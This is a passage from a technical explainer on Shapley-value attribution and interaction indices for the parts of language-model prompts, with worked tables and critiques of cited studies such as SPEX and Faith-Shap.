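This equals the instruction's effect when added alone, plus half the interaction. The table applies this formula to four games. In the last row, the baseline is the positive question with the positive review, and the full prompt is the negative question with the negative review. The last column gives the change in output when the instruction in the full prompt reverts to its baseline.

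| Game | Neither | Instruction only | Input only | Both | Shapley values | Interaction | Instruction back to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Both needed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| Either is enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Review table | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 and 0 | +1.80 | −0.90 |

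The first three games have the same Shapley values, but deleting the instruction removes half the output in the additive game, all of it when both parts are needed, and none of it when either part is enough. A developer who read 0.5 as the output lost by deleting the instruction would be right only in the additive game.

When both the instruction and the input are needed, they are interchangeable and the total is 1, so symmetry and efficiency require a value of 0.5 for each. These values are correct and divide the credit reasonably, but they don't predict what happens when one part changes.

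In the review table, each part has two opposite effects that cancel, so its value is 0. These values correctly sum to the total change, which is also 0, but an auditor who concluded that neither part mattered would be wrong about both.

Kumar and colleagues give a more troubling example of the same cancellation. Their invented admissions model uses only gender, g, and department, d, and admits applicants whose score, g + d − 2gd, is above 0. Men have g = −1 and everyone else has g = 1, while the two departments have d = 1 and d = −1. A woman who applies to department 1 scores 0 and is rejected, but a man applying to the same department would score 2 and be admitted. If g and d each average 0 among applicants, the Shapley values of gender and department for her rejection are both 0.

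An additive attribution loses information because it has fewer numbers than the game has outputs. A game with two parts has four outputs, but the baseline output and the two Shapley values are only three numbers, so many different games fit them. With ten parts, there are 1,024 outputs and only 11 numbers. The Shapley values add up to the total change from the baseline to the full prompt, but they don't determine what happens if one part changes alone.

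### The baseline is part of the question

The next table keeps the full prompt from the review example (the negative question about the negative review) and changes only the baseline. The last row uses outputs that aren't in the review table, and assumes that P(yes) is 0.20 when the model is given the question without a review and 0 when there is no question.

| Baseline for the question | Baseline for the review | Question's value | Review's value | Interaction |
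|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive question | Positive review | 0 | 0 | 1.80 |
| Positive question | Same negative review | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Either question at random | Either review at random | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.45 |
| Nothing | Nothing | 0.575 | 0.375 | 0.75 |

The model and the prompt are the same in every row, but the question's value ranges from 0 to 0.90 depending on the baseline. The second row shows why the model answers "yes" to this question and not to the opposite question about the same review. The last row compares the full prompt with an empty one. The interaction also depends on the baseline. It disappears in the second row because the review never changes, so a finding of no interaction holds only for the baseline used.

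*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, describes three common ways to define v. The first replaces absent parts with a fixed reference. The second averages over many replacements, regardless of which parts remain. The third averages only over replacements that tend to occur with the remaining parts. The two averages agree only if the parts are statistically independent, which is rarely true of real prompts. For example, a question about sentiment usually comes with a review, but the second method might pair it with a tax form.

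The survey also mentions a paraphrase as a possible reference. For an instruction, the attribution would then measure prompt sensitivity, and a model that is stable to rewording should give the instruction a value near 0. The same instruction could have a very large value if the reference were deletion instead. Both values are correct, but readers couldn't tell which one was meant if a report gave only "the importance of the instruction."

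Some baselines also produce prompts that a model rarely receives. To score "not" in the film review, the exact Shapley formula requires the model's output for fragments such as "It not heartwarming", which, as Chen and colleagues point out, hardly ever occur in real text. Replacing each missing word with a neutral token doesn't fully solve this. Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024), in *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, used padding tokens for this purpose when they measured how strongly pairs of words interact in GPT-2 and BERT. A mask is a natural choice for BERT, which was trained to fill in masked words, but most chat models weren't trained this way, so a mask may be unfamiliar input for them.

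Deleting an instruction raises a similar problem, because the model may guess the task from the labels in the template or ask the user what to do. The measured "effect of the instruction" then depends on how the model handles an incomplete request. Incomplete prompts also count heavily in the Shapley average. With ten parts, half the weight in a part's Shapley value goes to cases in which at most four of the other nine are present.

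### Shapley residuals

Kumar and colleagues' residuals measure how far a game is from one in which every part adds a fixed amount. They picture each set of parts as a corner of a cube, with an edge between any two sets that differ by one part. Two parts give a square with four corners and four edges. The residual of part i takes three steps to compute:

1. On every edge where i joins a set, write the change in output. Write 0 on all other edges.
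2. Find the game whose differences along the edges come closest to these numbers, by least squares.
3. Subtract that game's differences from the numbers written in step 1. What remains on the edges is the residual.

The fitted game also gives the Shapley value, as its output for the full set minus its output for the empty set. Kumar and colleagues prove that a part's residual is zero on every edge exactly when the part adds the same amount to every set.

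With two parts, the length of the residual (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is half the size of the interaction. It is 0 in the additive game, 0.5 when both parts are needed or either is enough, and 0.9 in the review table. A part's Shapley value is midway between its effect when the other part is absent and its effect when the other part is present, and the residual's length is the distance from the Shapley value to either effect. In the review table, the instruction's two effects are −0.9 and +0.9, so its Shapley value could be reported as 0 ± 0.9.

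The same thing happens in models trained on real data. Kumar and colleagues trained a small decision tree to predict whether an office was occupied from the light level and the hour. For one light reading, knowing the light raised the predicted probability by 0.16 if the hour was unknown, but lowered it by 0.24 if the hour was known to be 10. The Shapley value of the light is the average of these two effects, −0.04, which looks negligible. Half the interaction is 0.20, so a reader who saw that residual printed beside the value would have known that the light's effect depends on the hour.

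A residual can also be defined for a set of parts, which helps locate an interaction. Take the functions x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and x₁ + 2x₂x₃, where each variable averages 0 and varies independently. At (1, 1, 1), both functions equal 3 and all their Shapley values are 1, but raising x₂ from 1 to 2 adds 1 to the first function and 2 to the second. In the second function, x₂ and x₃ each have a non-zero residual, while x₁ and the pair {x₂, x₃} have residuals of zero. This shows that x₂ and x₃ interact with each other and with nothing else.

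There are several limits to what a residual can show:

- Its length has no sign, so it is the same whether both parts are needed or either is enough.
- It inherits the baseline. If v averages only over replacements that tend to occur with the remaining parts, even a perfectly additive model can have non-zero residuals, because the features are correlated in the data.
- An exact calculation needs the output for every set of parts. Kumar and colleagues put the practical limit at 20 to 30 variables, which is enough for the sections of a prompt but not for its individual words.
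- They didn't test whether residuals help people make better decisions.

### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general result about any attribution method that is both complete and linear. A complete method's attributions sum to the model's output minus its average output under the baseline. If a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a linear method gives each feature the value it would get if its function were the whole model. This sense of "linear" differs from the linearity axiom above. SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values, meets both conditions. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a path from the baseline to the input.

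The theorem is about a user who sees only the attribution and wants to know how the output responds to modest changes in one feature. For example, a rejected loan applicant might ask whether a higher income would raise the score. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any behaviour near the input and any attribution value, some model has both. Two models can therefore have identical attributions even if the output rises with income in one and falls with income in the other.

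The theorem limits any test that uses the attribution to decide between "rising" and "falling". The test's lowest probability of being right over all the rising models and its lowest over all the falling ones sum to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves.

This failure doesn't require any interaction. With a single feature, a complete attribution is the output minus the average baseline output, which doesn't measure the slope near the input. Suppose an instruction raises the probability of a correct answer from 0.50 to 0.90 compared with no instruction. The instruction's attribution is 0.40 whether a paraphrase would score 0.90 or 0.30. An attribution computed by deleting an instruction therefore can't show how sensitive the model is to the instruction's wording, even if the instruction doesn't interact with anything else in the prompt.

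The proof rests on three conditions:

- The features take continuous values. Bilodeau and colleagues say the result extends to discrete features with more than a few values, but a part that can only be present or absent has no nearby values to ask about.
- The baseline puts some weight outside the range of changes that the user cares about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to include simple piecewise linear functions with the behaviour in question. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this. Linear models don't, and these methods describe linear models correctly.

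The theorem is also a worst-case result. It proves that attributions are misleading for some models, but not that they are misleading for a particular trained model. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested small trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They checked whether attributions could reveal if raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Simpler methods based on the slope near the input did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but not on the image datasets. The experiments included no language models.

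A study of cancer trials cited by Bilodeau and colleagues made the inference that the theorem rules out. It took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the trial's survival estimate. A zero can also result from opposite effects that cancel, as in the review table.

They propose querying the model directly instead. For ten image features, they estimate that about 20,000 queries would detect a given level of sensitivity more than 90% of the time, assuming a limit on how steeply the output can change. Checking one proposed rewording of an instruction takes much less computation, because it needs only one extra run per item, plus repeats if the output is noisy.

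*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports a different impossibility result. Scores for single features can't represent even very simple functions with only one group of correlated features, though scores for groups of features can.

### Can a transformer be additive?

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which use attention to combine information from different tokens. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) proves that a simplified transformer can't compute an additive function of its tokens unless the function is constant or depends only on the first token.

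The proof compares texts that repeat one word. Suppose "perfect" adds 1.5 to the log-odds of a positive label. An additive model then scores "perfect perfect" 1.5 higher than "perfect". But attention takes a weighted average of the tokens' vectors, with weights that sum to 1. If all the vectors are identical, their average is the same for one copy as for ten, so the output is the same too. This holds for any number of layers, because each layer passes identical vectors to the next.

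The simplification is that this transformer has no positional information. Real models have it, so they can in principle tell one "perfect" from ten. Leemann and colleagues argue that positional information makes little practical difference, because the network would have to undo the averaging for every possible text, and there are far too many texts for a network of realistic size. This argument is weaker than the proof, because a network that could tell how long a text is could undo the averaging for all texts with the same calculation, multiplying the average by the length.

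Their experiments are better evidence about real models. They trained BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2, all with positional information, on artificial texts whose labels followed an additive rule with ten words. When they tested the models on repetitions of "perfect", the output stayed almost constant as the number of repetitions changed, however many layers the models had. Simple fully connected networks, by contrast, learned the rule fairly well. Shapley values couldn't recover the rule from BERT or GPT-2, since they overstated the importance of "perfect" in short texts and understated it in long ones.

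The theorem doesn't show that effects must interact in prompts of a fixed length. Leemann and colleagues' own alternative to the additive model makes this clear. It gives each token a value, which is its effect when it appears alone, and an importance, which sets its weight beside other tokens:

log-odds = Σ weight × value, where each weight is proportional to e^importance and the weights sum to 1

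A transformer can provably represent any model of this form. If every token has the same importance, the log-odds are the plain average of the values, which is an additive function when the number of tokens is fixed. But the simplified transformer can't stay additive as the number of tokens changes.

The result therefore matters more when the baseline deletes words, which shortens the text, than when it replaces each word with a padding token, which keeps the length the same. The result is compatible with the nearly additive cue effects that Boix-Adsera and Tessler measured, because every slot in their templates held a cue. It gives no reason to think that a particular pair of instructions must interact with a particular pair of inputs.

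### When one number per part is enough

A single number per part can still rank the parts well. Leemann and colleagues added words back to film reviews in order of their scores and measured how quickly the model's original prediction returned. On average, SHAP's ranking did as well as the ranking from their two-score model. The two-score model had a clear advantage only in predicting how much the output would change. When up to ten random words were removed, its squared error was as much as 70% lower than that of the next best method.

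Rankings have weaknesses too. A part whose positive and negative effects cancel gets a value near 0 and ranks last, as the question does in the review table. Attribution methods also often disagree on the ranking. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

Single numbers also work well if interactions are small. With two parts, the error from treating a Shapley value as the effect of changing one part is half the interaction, so an interaction of 0.02 causes an error of 0.01. The choice of output scale can also help. If the log-odds start at −4 and two edits each add 2, the residual has a length of 0.14 in probability and 0 in log-odds. Reporting the values in log-odds then loses nothing, provided the reader wants an answer in log-odds.

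The Shapley axioms suit users who need to divide a total. For example, a company splitting a fee among the owners of several documents that a model had used for one answer would need shares that add up to the fee and treat equal contributions equally. The axioms are less relevant to a developer deciding which line of a prompt to delete, who needs to predict the effect of each deletion.

When a prompt has only a few parts, there is little reason to report Shapley values without the residuals. An exact Shapley calculation already requires the model's output for every set of parts, so computing the residuals takes no further runs. With two parts, the signed interaction is more useful than the length of the residual because, together with the baseline output and the two Shapley values, it determines all four outputs. With three or more parts, there are several interactions to report, and interaction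 indices differ in how they assign numbers to them. Sarpong and Commey recommend that studies state the assumptions behind their attributions, including the baseline.

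## How do Shapley interaction indices divide a joint effect?

An interaction index assigns numbers to sets of parts as well as to single parts, so it can represent a joint effect without splitting it among the parts. Several indices extend the Shapley value this way. They can give the same pair of parts different numbers, even for the same model, prompt and baseline, because each summarises the same AND interactions by a different rule.

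### AND interactions

An AND interaction is the effect that appears only when every part in a set is present. Game theorists call it the Harsanyi dividend, and mathematicians call it the Möbius coefficient. With v(T) again standing for the output when only the parts in T are present, the AND interaction of a set S is

a(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T)

where the sum runs over every subset T of S, including the empty set and S itself. For a single part, this is the change from adding the part to the baseline. For a pair, it is the difference of differences. For three parts A, B and C, it is

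a(ABC) = v(ABC) − v(AB) − v(AC) − v(BC) + v(A) + v(B) + v(C) − v(none)

The formula takes v(S) and subtracts everything that the smaller sets inside S already explain. Adding the AND interactions back together therefore rebuilds the output for every set of parts, not only for the full prompt:

v(S) = Σ a(R), summed over every subset R of S

With the positive question and the positive review as the baseline in the review table, the AND interactions are −0.90 for the question, −0.90 for the review and +1.80 for the pair, as calculated earlier. Adding only the question's interaction to the baseline output of 0.95 gives 0.05, which is P(yes) for the negative question about the positive review. Adding all three interactions gives 0.95, which is P(yes) for the negative question about the negative review.

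AND interactions also distinguish games with the same Shapley values. For example, the interaction between two parts is +1 if both are needed and −1 if either is enough.

This list keeps all the information, but it is as long as the list of outputs. Twenty parts have over a million AND interactions, and a hundred words have about 10³⁰. The values for large sets are also sensitive to noise. The AND interaction of a ten-part set adds and subtracts 1,024 outputs, so if the outputs have independent random errors of the same typical size, the error in the total is typically 32 times as large as the error in one output.

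Researchers therefore usually limit the order of an explanation, which is the size of the largest set that gets a number. At order two, ten parts need only 55 numbers, one for each part and one for each pair. Larger sets can still have AND interactions, so each index needs a rule for handling them. The Shapley value is the order-one case. It divides every AND interaction equally among the parts in its set, so a part's value is the sum of a(R)/|R| over all the sets R that contain it.

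### Three interaction indices

The three best-known indices all satisfy versions of the linearity, symmetry and dummy axioms extended to sets. At order one, adding the efficiency axiom leaves only the Shapley value. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) explain in *Faith-Shap* that many indices satisfy all four axioms at higher orders, so choosing one requires a further condition.

The formulas use a quantity called the discrete derivative, Δ(S, T). It is the interaction among the parts in S when the parts in T are also present. For a pair i and j,

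Δ(ij, T) = v(T with both) − v(T with i) − v(T with j) + v(T)

When T is empty, this is the AND interaction of the pair.

Grabisch and Roubens introduced the Shapley interaction index in 1999. For a prompt with n parts, it is a weighted average of the discrete derivative over every set T of other parts:

SII(S) = Σ [ |T|! (n − |S| − |T|)! / (n − |S| + 1)! ] × Δ(S, T)

The Shapley interaction index has a distinguishing recursive axiom, which requires the interaction of i and j to equal the Shapley value of i when j is always present minus the Shapley value of i when j is always absent. Single parts keep their ordinary Shapley values, which already sum to the whole change in output. The index adds the pairwise interactions to that sum, so it violates the efficiency axiom unless the interactions sum to zero.

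Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, restored efficiency. At order k, their index is

- STI(S) = a(S) if S has fewer than k parts
- STI(S) = (k/n) Σ Δ(S, T) / C(n − 1, |T|) if S has exactly k parts

where C(n − 1, |T|) is the number of ways to choose |T| parts from n − 1. The distinguishing axiom, called interaction distribution, forbids any AND interaction from adding to the numbers of smaller sets below order k. Sets of size k absorb everything larger.

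Faith-Shap starts from prediction instead. Tsai and colleagues look for the numbers E that best rebuild the output for every set of parts when no set larger than k gets a number:

minimise Σ μ(S) × [ v(S) − Σ E(R) ]²

The inner sum runs over the subsets R of S with at most k parts. The weight μ(S) is proportional to (n − 1) / [C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|)]. The fit must be exact for the empty set and for the full prompt. Among indices that come from this kind of weighted fit, only Faith-Shap satisfies linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency. At order one, it gives the Shapley value.

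All three indices can be rewritten as rules for dividing AND interactions. The table shows how each index, at order two, divides an AND interaction of size 1 that involves t parts, where t is at least 2.

| Index | Each part in the set | Each pair in the set | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 1/t | 1/(t − 1) | 1 + t/2 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 2/[t(t − 1)] | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −2(t − 2)/[t(t + 1)] | 6/[t(t + 1)] | 1 |

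### An instruction, a format cue and an input

Suppose a program sends a model a prompt with three parts: an instruction to classify a review, a format cue asking for JSON, and the review itself. The score is 1 if the program reads a correct label from the reply and 0 otherwise. Without the instruction, the prompt doesn't specify the task. Without the review, there is nothing to classify, and without the cue, the program can't parse the reply. In this idealised case, the score is 1 with all three parts and 0 if any part is missing.

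The AND interaction of the three parts is 1, and all the others are 0. Order-two indices have no term for a three-way effect, so each index spreads it over the single parts and pairs. The last three columns show the outputs you get by adding up the numbers for the parts that are present.

| Index | Each part | Each pair | Sum of all six | One part present | Two parts present | All three present |
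|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2.5 | 0.33 | 1.17 | 2.5 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 | −0.17 | 0.17 | 1 |
| True output | | | | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The Shapley interaction index gives each pair 1/2 because it averages over whether the third part is present. For example, the instruction and the review have an interaction of 1 when the format cue is present and 0 when it is absent, and the index weights the two cases equally. So 1/2 correctly measures how much the review changes the instruction's effect on average. But the three individual values and three pair values sum to 2.5, while the output rose by only 1, so they can't be read as shares of that increase.

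Under Shapley-Taylor, the 0 for the instruction means that the instruction has no effect when added alone. The 1/3 for each pair is a share of the three-way effect, which the index divides among the pairs because it is limited to order two. The instruction and the review have no effect without the format cue, though a reader could easily take their 1/3 to mean that they do.

Faith-Shap's −1/6 is the most likely to mislead. The instruction never lowers the output, and a developer who deleted it because of the negative value would break the program. The value is a coefficient in a best-fitting approximation, where it partly offsets the pair terms. Without the single-part terms, the approximation would predict 0.5 for two parts, where the true output is 0. The squared errors of Faith-Shap's approximation over the six incomplete prompts sum to 0.17, compared with 0.33 for Shapley-Taylor.

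Dhamdhere and colleagues work through a similar function in which each of three parts adds 1 and all three together add a further c. They get c/2 per pair from the Shapley interaction index and c/3 from Shapley-Taylor, which agrees with the table. They also try to repair the Shapley interaction index by subtracting half of each pair's number from the Shapley value of each of its two parts. They report the repaired main effect as 1 − c/3, but their formula gives 1 + c/3 − c/2 = 1 − c/6, so the main effect turns negative when c exceeds 6, not 3. Their objection still holds, because a negative number is a strange way to describe a part that always helps when c is positive.

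Raising the limit to order three removes the problem for Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap, which both assign 1 to the triple and 0 to everything else. The Shapley interaction index also assigns 1 to the triple but leaves its other values unchanged, so they all add up to 3.5.

### Examples that favour different indices

Dhamdhere and colleagues also consider a majority game, in which any two of three parts are enough to raise the output from 0 to 1. The Shapley interaction index gives every pair 0, which they find unexpected because no part raises the output alone. Two parts have an interaction of +1 when the third is absent and −1 when it is present, so the average is 0. The same kind of cancellation hides the main effects in the review table, but here it hides the pairwise interactions. Shapley-Taylor gives each pair 1/3 and each single part 0.

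Faith-Shap also gives each pair 0 here and each single part 1/3, so at order two it describes the majority game as additive. This is still the best approximation by Faith-Shap's own standard. It predicts 1/3 for one part and 2/3 for two, where the true outputs are 0 and 1, and its total squared error is half that of Shapley-Taylor. A pair interaction of zero therefore doesn't show that two parts act separately, unless the index is a plain AND interaction or the prompt has no interactions among three or more parts.

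Tsai and colleagues chose an example that is unfavorable to Shapley-Taylor. Eleven people work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each person adds 1 to the payoff, and each pair subtracts 0.1 because its members may not cooperate. Faith-Shap gives 0.95 per person and −0.091 per pair, close to the 1 and −0.1 used to generate the payoffs. Shapley-Taylor gives each person 0, since nobody can do the task alone, and each pair +0.1, which has the wrong sign. The Shapley interaction index gives 0.5 per person and 0 per pair.

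The choice of index should depend on the reader's goal. Faith-Shap suits predicting outputs for prompts with parts missing. The Shapley interaction index suits finding out whether one part changes another's effect on average, and Shapley-Taylor keeps the effect a part has alone separate from everything else. For a prompt with three or four parts, printing all 8 or 16 AND interactions is better, since all three indices can be computed from them.

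*More Is Not Always Better* (2026) shows that a complete calculation is practical for a few parts. It treats five instruction components of an agent's scaffolding as the players and covers all 32 combinations. It finds 183 violations of submodularity, the rule that adding other components never increases how much a component helps. When this rule fails, a developer who adds the most helpful component at each step can miss a better combination whose members help only together. The pattern of interference between components also reversed between an 8-billion and a 70-billion-parameter model. Noise can cause some violations when the true interactions are close to zero, so the count alone doesn't measure the strength of the interactions.

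### Estimating interactions in long prompts

Exact calculation becomes impossible when the parts are words or sentences, so researchers estimate the indices from a sample of masked prompts. *SHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues, 2023) introduced one sampling method, with proven accuracy guarantees, for every index that is a weighted sum of discrete derivatives. The weights must depend only on the sizes of the sets. But the number of sets to estimate still grows quickly with the number of parts, and later papers put the practical limit at about 20.

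The number of model runs needed for an estimate also depends on the index. Tsai and colleagues explained a BERT model's judgments of 15-word film reviews, for which an exact calculation takes 32,768 runs. Faith-Shap needed 887 runs to bring the average squared error for pairs below 0.001, while Shapley-Taylor needed 2,781 and the Shapley interaction index 3,960. The comparison favours Faith-Shap somewhat, because the researchers estimated it by regression and the other two by sampling random orders.

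#### SPEX

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) handles up to about 1,000 parts by assuming that only a few sets of parts have large interactions (sparsity) and that those sets are small, usually with fewer than five members (low degree).

SPEX doesn't estimate AND interactions directly. It uses Fourier terms, each of which adds or subtracts a fixed amount depending on whether an even or odd number of the parts in a set are masked. A Fourier term is an average over all the masked prompts, so errors in single outputs have little effect on it, whereas an AND interaction can amplify them. The search has three steps:

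1. SPEX masks the prompt in structured patterns, chosen so that the Fourier terms combine into a few hundred sums. If only a few terms are large, many of these sums contain just one large term.
2. It shifts the patterns and runs the model again. Each shift keeps or flips the sign of a term depending on which parts the term involves, so the sequence of signs identifies the set. An error-correcting code, of the kind used in telecommunications, allows for noise.
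3. It subtracts the terms it has found, which leaves more sums with only one large term, and repeats the search.

The number of runs grows only with the logarithm of the number of parts, but it is high even for a prompt with few parts. A prompt with 100 parts takes about 20,000 runs. A full list of its sets of up to five parts would have about 79 million entries.

Kang and colleagues masked prompts at random and measured accuracy as the share of the variation in outputs that the fitted terms predicted. They used film reviews with DistilBERT and two question-answering datasets with Llama 3.2 3B. On long inputs, SPEX did up to 20% better than methods that give each part one number. Because a random mask hides about half the words, high accuracy on this test doesn't guarantee accurate predictions for small edits to a complete prompt, the kind developers usually make.

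For HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several articles, the interactions were also compared with sentences that people had marked as necessary. SPEX's ten strongest interactions matched the marked sentences better than those from third-order Faith-Shap. In one example with 128 sentences, its strongest three-way interaction consisted of exactly the three marked sentences. However, a term consisting of a single marked sentence also gets the maximum score, even though it doesn't show that the model combined anything. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) raises the related objection that the annotations list the necessary facts without specifying how they combine, so they can't confirm the structure that SPEX reports.

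Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to investigate a wrong answer. They changed the trolley problem so that the trolley was heading away from the five people, and asked GPT-4o mini whether it was true that "You should not pull the lever." The model answered "false" 92.1% of the time. Single-word Shapley values attributed the error to the two mentions of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among those two words together with "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle. Changing those words and asking again would test this explanation.

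#### ProxySPEX

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut the number of runs about tenfold by also assuming that interactions are hierarchical. If three parts have a large Fourier term together, the pairs and single parts within the set usually have large terms too. They checked this on 20 examples from sentiment analysis and image captioning by removing one part at a time from the set behind each of the largest terms. More than 80% of the resulting smaller sets also had terms among the largest. But the terms came from SPEX, so the check covers only cases in which SPEX already worked well.

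ProxySPEX runs the model on randomly masked prompts, trains gradient-boosted trees, a standard prediction method, to predict its outputs, and then calculates the Fourier terms from the trees. Keeping about 200 terms loses almost no accuracy. In the experiments, a prompt with 100 parts took between about 1,300 and 5,300 runs. The results were 15% to 25% more accurate than LASSO, a regression that gives each part one number and sets the small ones to zero. Shapley values were much less accurate than LASSO on this measure, and in some cases they predicted the outputs less well than the average output would.

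Butler and colleagues found in simulations that the trees do poorly when interactions are sparse but not hierarchical. The review table is an example, with Fourier terms of 0.50 for the empty set, 0 for the question, 0 for the review and 0.45 for the pair. A tree is built one split at a time, and splitting on the question or the review alone doesn't improve the fit, so among hundreds of parts the tree may never find the pair. ProxySPEX is therefore likely to miss an instruction that reverses a task if the baseline is the opposite instruction. The experiments used masks as the baseline, and in that case the single parts may have their own effects that lead the tree to the pair.

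The three-part example is the reverse case, with a single AND interaction but eight Fourier terms of equal size. There is one term for each subset, so the example is perfectly hierarchical. Whether interactions look sparse therefore depends partly on how they are written down. Once the Fourier terms are known, fixed formulas convert them into AND interactions or any of the three indices, so researchers can choose an index without running the model again.

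### Interactions and linguistic structure

Interactions can show whether a phrase affects a model's output differently from the sum of its words' separate effects. In one review that Tsai and colleagues studied, "Never forgot" had a Faith-Shap interaction of +0.818 toward a positive verdict, although each word alone counted toward a negative one. In another, "only good" had an interaction of −0.375, although both words were positive alone.

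Singhvi and colleagues looked for such patterns across many sentences from Wikipedia. They masked two tokens, separately and together, and measured how GPT-2's or BERT's predictions for another token changed:

interaction = ‖ v(all) − v(without A) − v(without B) + v(without both) ‖ / ‖ v(all) ‖

Here v is the vector of probabilities for all possible tokens, and the double bars denote vector length. They call this measure a Shapley-Taylor index, but it is a single discrete derivative taken with all the other words present, whereas the actual index averages over many sets of other words. In the three-part example, it would give every pair 1 instead of 1/3. Like the length of a Shapley residual, it has no sign.

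Distance had the largest influence on how strongly two tokens interacted. In both GPT-2 and BERT, tokens interacted less the further apart they were, and less the further they were from the token being predicted. Nearby tokens interacted much more strongly in GPT-2 than in BERT.

The researchers then compared pairs of words that were the same distance apart in the text. For each pair, they counted the grammatical links between the two words in a parse, such as the link between an adjective and its noun. Words separated by fewer links interacted more, and this relationship was stronger in BERT than in GPT-2, especially for words far apart in the text. Words in an idiom or other fixed expression also interacted more than average. In BERT this was true at all distances, while in GPT-2 it appeared mainly for words further apart and further from the predicted token.

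These results support the idea that interactions follow the structure of language and aren't just an artefact of the measure. They are less informative about instructions, because GPT-2 and BERT weren't trained to follow them. An instruction at the top of a long document also has to interact with text thousands of words away. If interactions in a current chat model faded with distance as they do in GPT-2, the model would be of little use for such prompts.

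### Adjectives in instructions

*Investigating Linguistic Steering* (Malmqvist, 2026) applied Shapley values to the wording of instructions. The players were 100 randomly chosen common adjectives that could appear in an instruction before a multiple-choice question. The output was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Five models (o3, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 70B, Phi-3 and DeepSeek-R1) answered 285 MMLU questions, each with 200 random combinations of adjectives.

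Malmqvist's figures don't support the paper's conclusion that a small subset of adjectives accounts for the vast majority of the effect. For Phi-3, the ten most influential adjectives had 13.0% of the total influence, barely more than the 10% they would have if all 100 were equal. For Llama 3 70B, the top ten had 28.9%, so influence was more concentrated, but this is still far from a majority.

Much of the ranking may also be noise, because estimating 100 values for a question from 200 right-or-wrong answers leaves large errors. When Malmqvist repeated the ranking on 50 ARC-Challenge science questions, the new ranking barely correlated with the same model's MMLU ranking (0.002 for Phi-3 and 0.019 for Llama 3 70B). Malmqvist takes this to mean that influential words differ from task to task, but noisy estimates would also produce correlations near zero. The correlation of 0.44 between o3 and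 GPT-4o mini, which come from the same developer, is some evidence of a real effect.

#### Changing the template

A follow-up experiment tested each model's five most influential adjectives in three templates. The original template placed the instruction before the question, the second placed it after the question, and the third asked the model to adopt the persona of an expert with the quality the adjective describes. These estimates are much more precise because the experiment used only five adjectives and 100 combinations per question.

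Moving the instruction to the end made the adjective's effect larger in 18 of the 25 cases. For Llama 3 70B, the average Shapley value of "sarcastic" went from −0.072 to −0.255, meaning that the word lowered accuracy by about 25 points instead of about 7. This interaction between wording and template is large enough to matter in practice.

The persona template often reversed the direction of an effect. The text reports 9 reversals out of 25, but the table marks 10. Several are too small to take seriously, including all three of o3's, which involve values of 0.002 or less, or about half a question out of 285. Others are larger, such as the change for "advanced" in DeepSeek-R1 from −0.005 to +0.049. A persona also changes what the model is asked to do, so the move from the start of the prompt to the end is a cleaner test of the template.

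#### Conditional Shapley values

Malmqvist also measured how adjectives affect each other, using conditional Shapley values. To find the value of adjective i given adjective j, j stays in every prompt, and the other adjectives play a new game:

v_j(S) = v(S with j) − v(j)

Malmqvist then compares the value of i in this game with its ordinary Shapley value. This is close to the recursive axiom of the Shapley interaction index, but that axiom uses the difference between i's value when j is always present and its value when j is always absent. The ordinary Shapley value already includes prompts with j, so Malmqvist's comparison understates the interaction. If both values come from the same set of adjectives, their difference is half the pair's Shapley-Taylor value at order two. In the three-part example, the instruction's value is 1/2 when the review is always present, and its ordinary Shapley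 value is 1/3. The difference is 1/6, and the pair's Shapley-Taylor value is 1/3.

According to Malmqvist, adjectives can amplify, dampen or reverse each other's effects in GPT-4o mini, while Phi-3 responds more literally. But the paper doesn't report any of the conditional values, so readers can't judge how large these interactions are. Its chart of correlations shows that, in o3, "academic" tended to help on the questions where "active", "bold" and "plain" hurt. This is evidence that an adjective's effect depends on the question, but it doesn't show that one adjective changes the effect of another, because two adjectives could have opposite effects on every question and their joint effect could still equal the sum of their separate effects.

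The interaction experiment could have been used to calculate all the AND interactions directly. Five adjectives have only 32 combinations, and the experiment used 500 runs per question for each model, which is enough to run every combination 15 times and estimate the noise in each interaction.

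## Can a model give the same answer while its interactions change?

A model can give the same answer under two templates even if the words of the question interact completely differently, because many different sets of AND interactions add up to the same total. In the example below, only two words of the question matter. The first four columns give the log-odds of the correct answer when a mask replaces the missing words.

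| | Neither word | First only | Second only | Both words | AND interaction of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | +2 |
| Template 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 |

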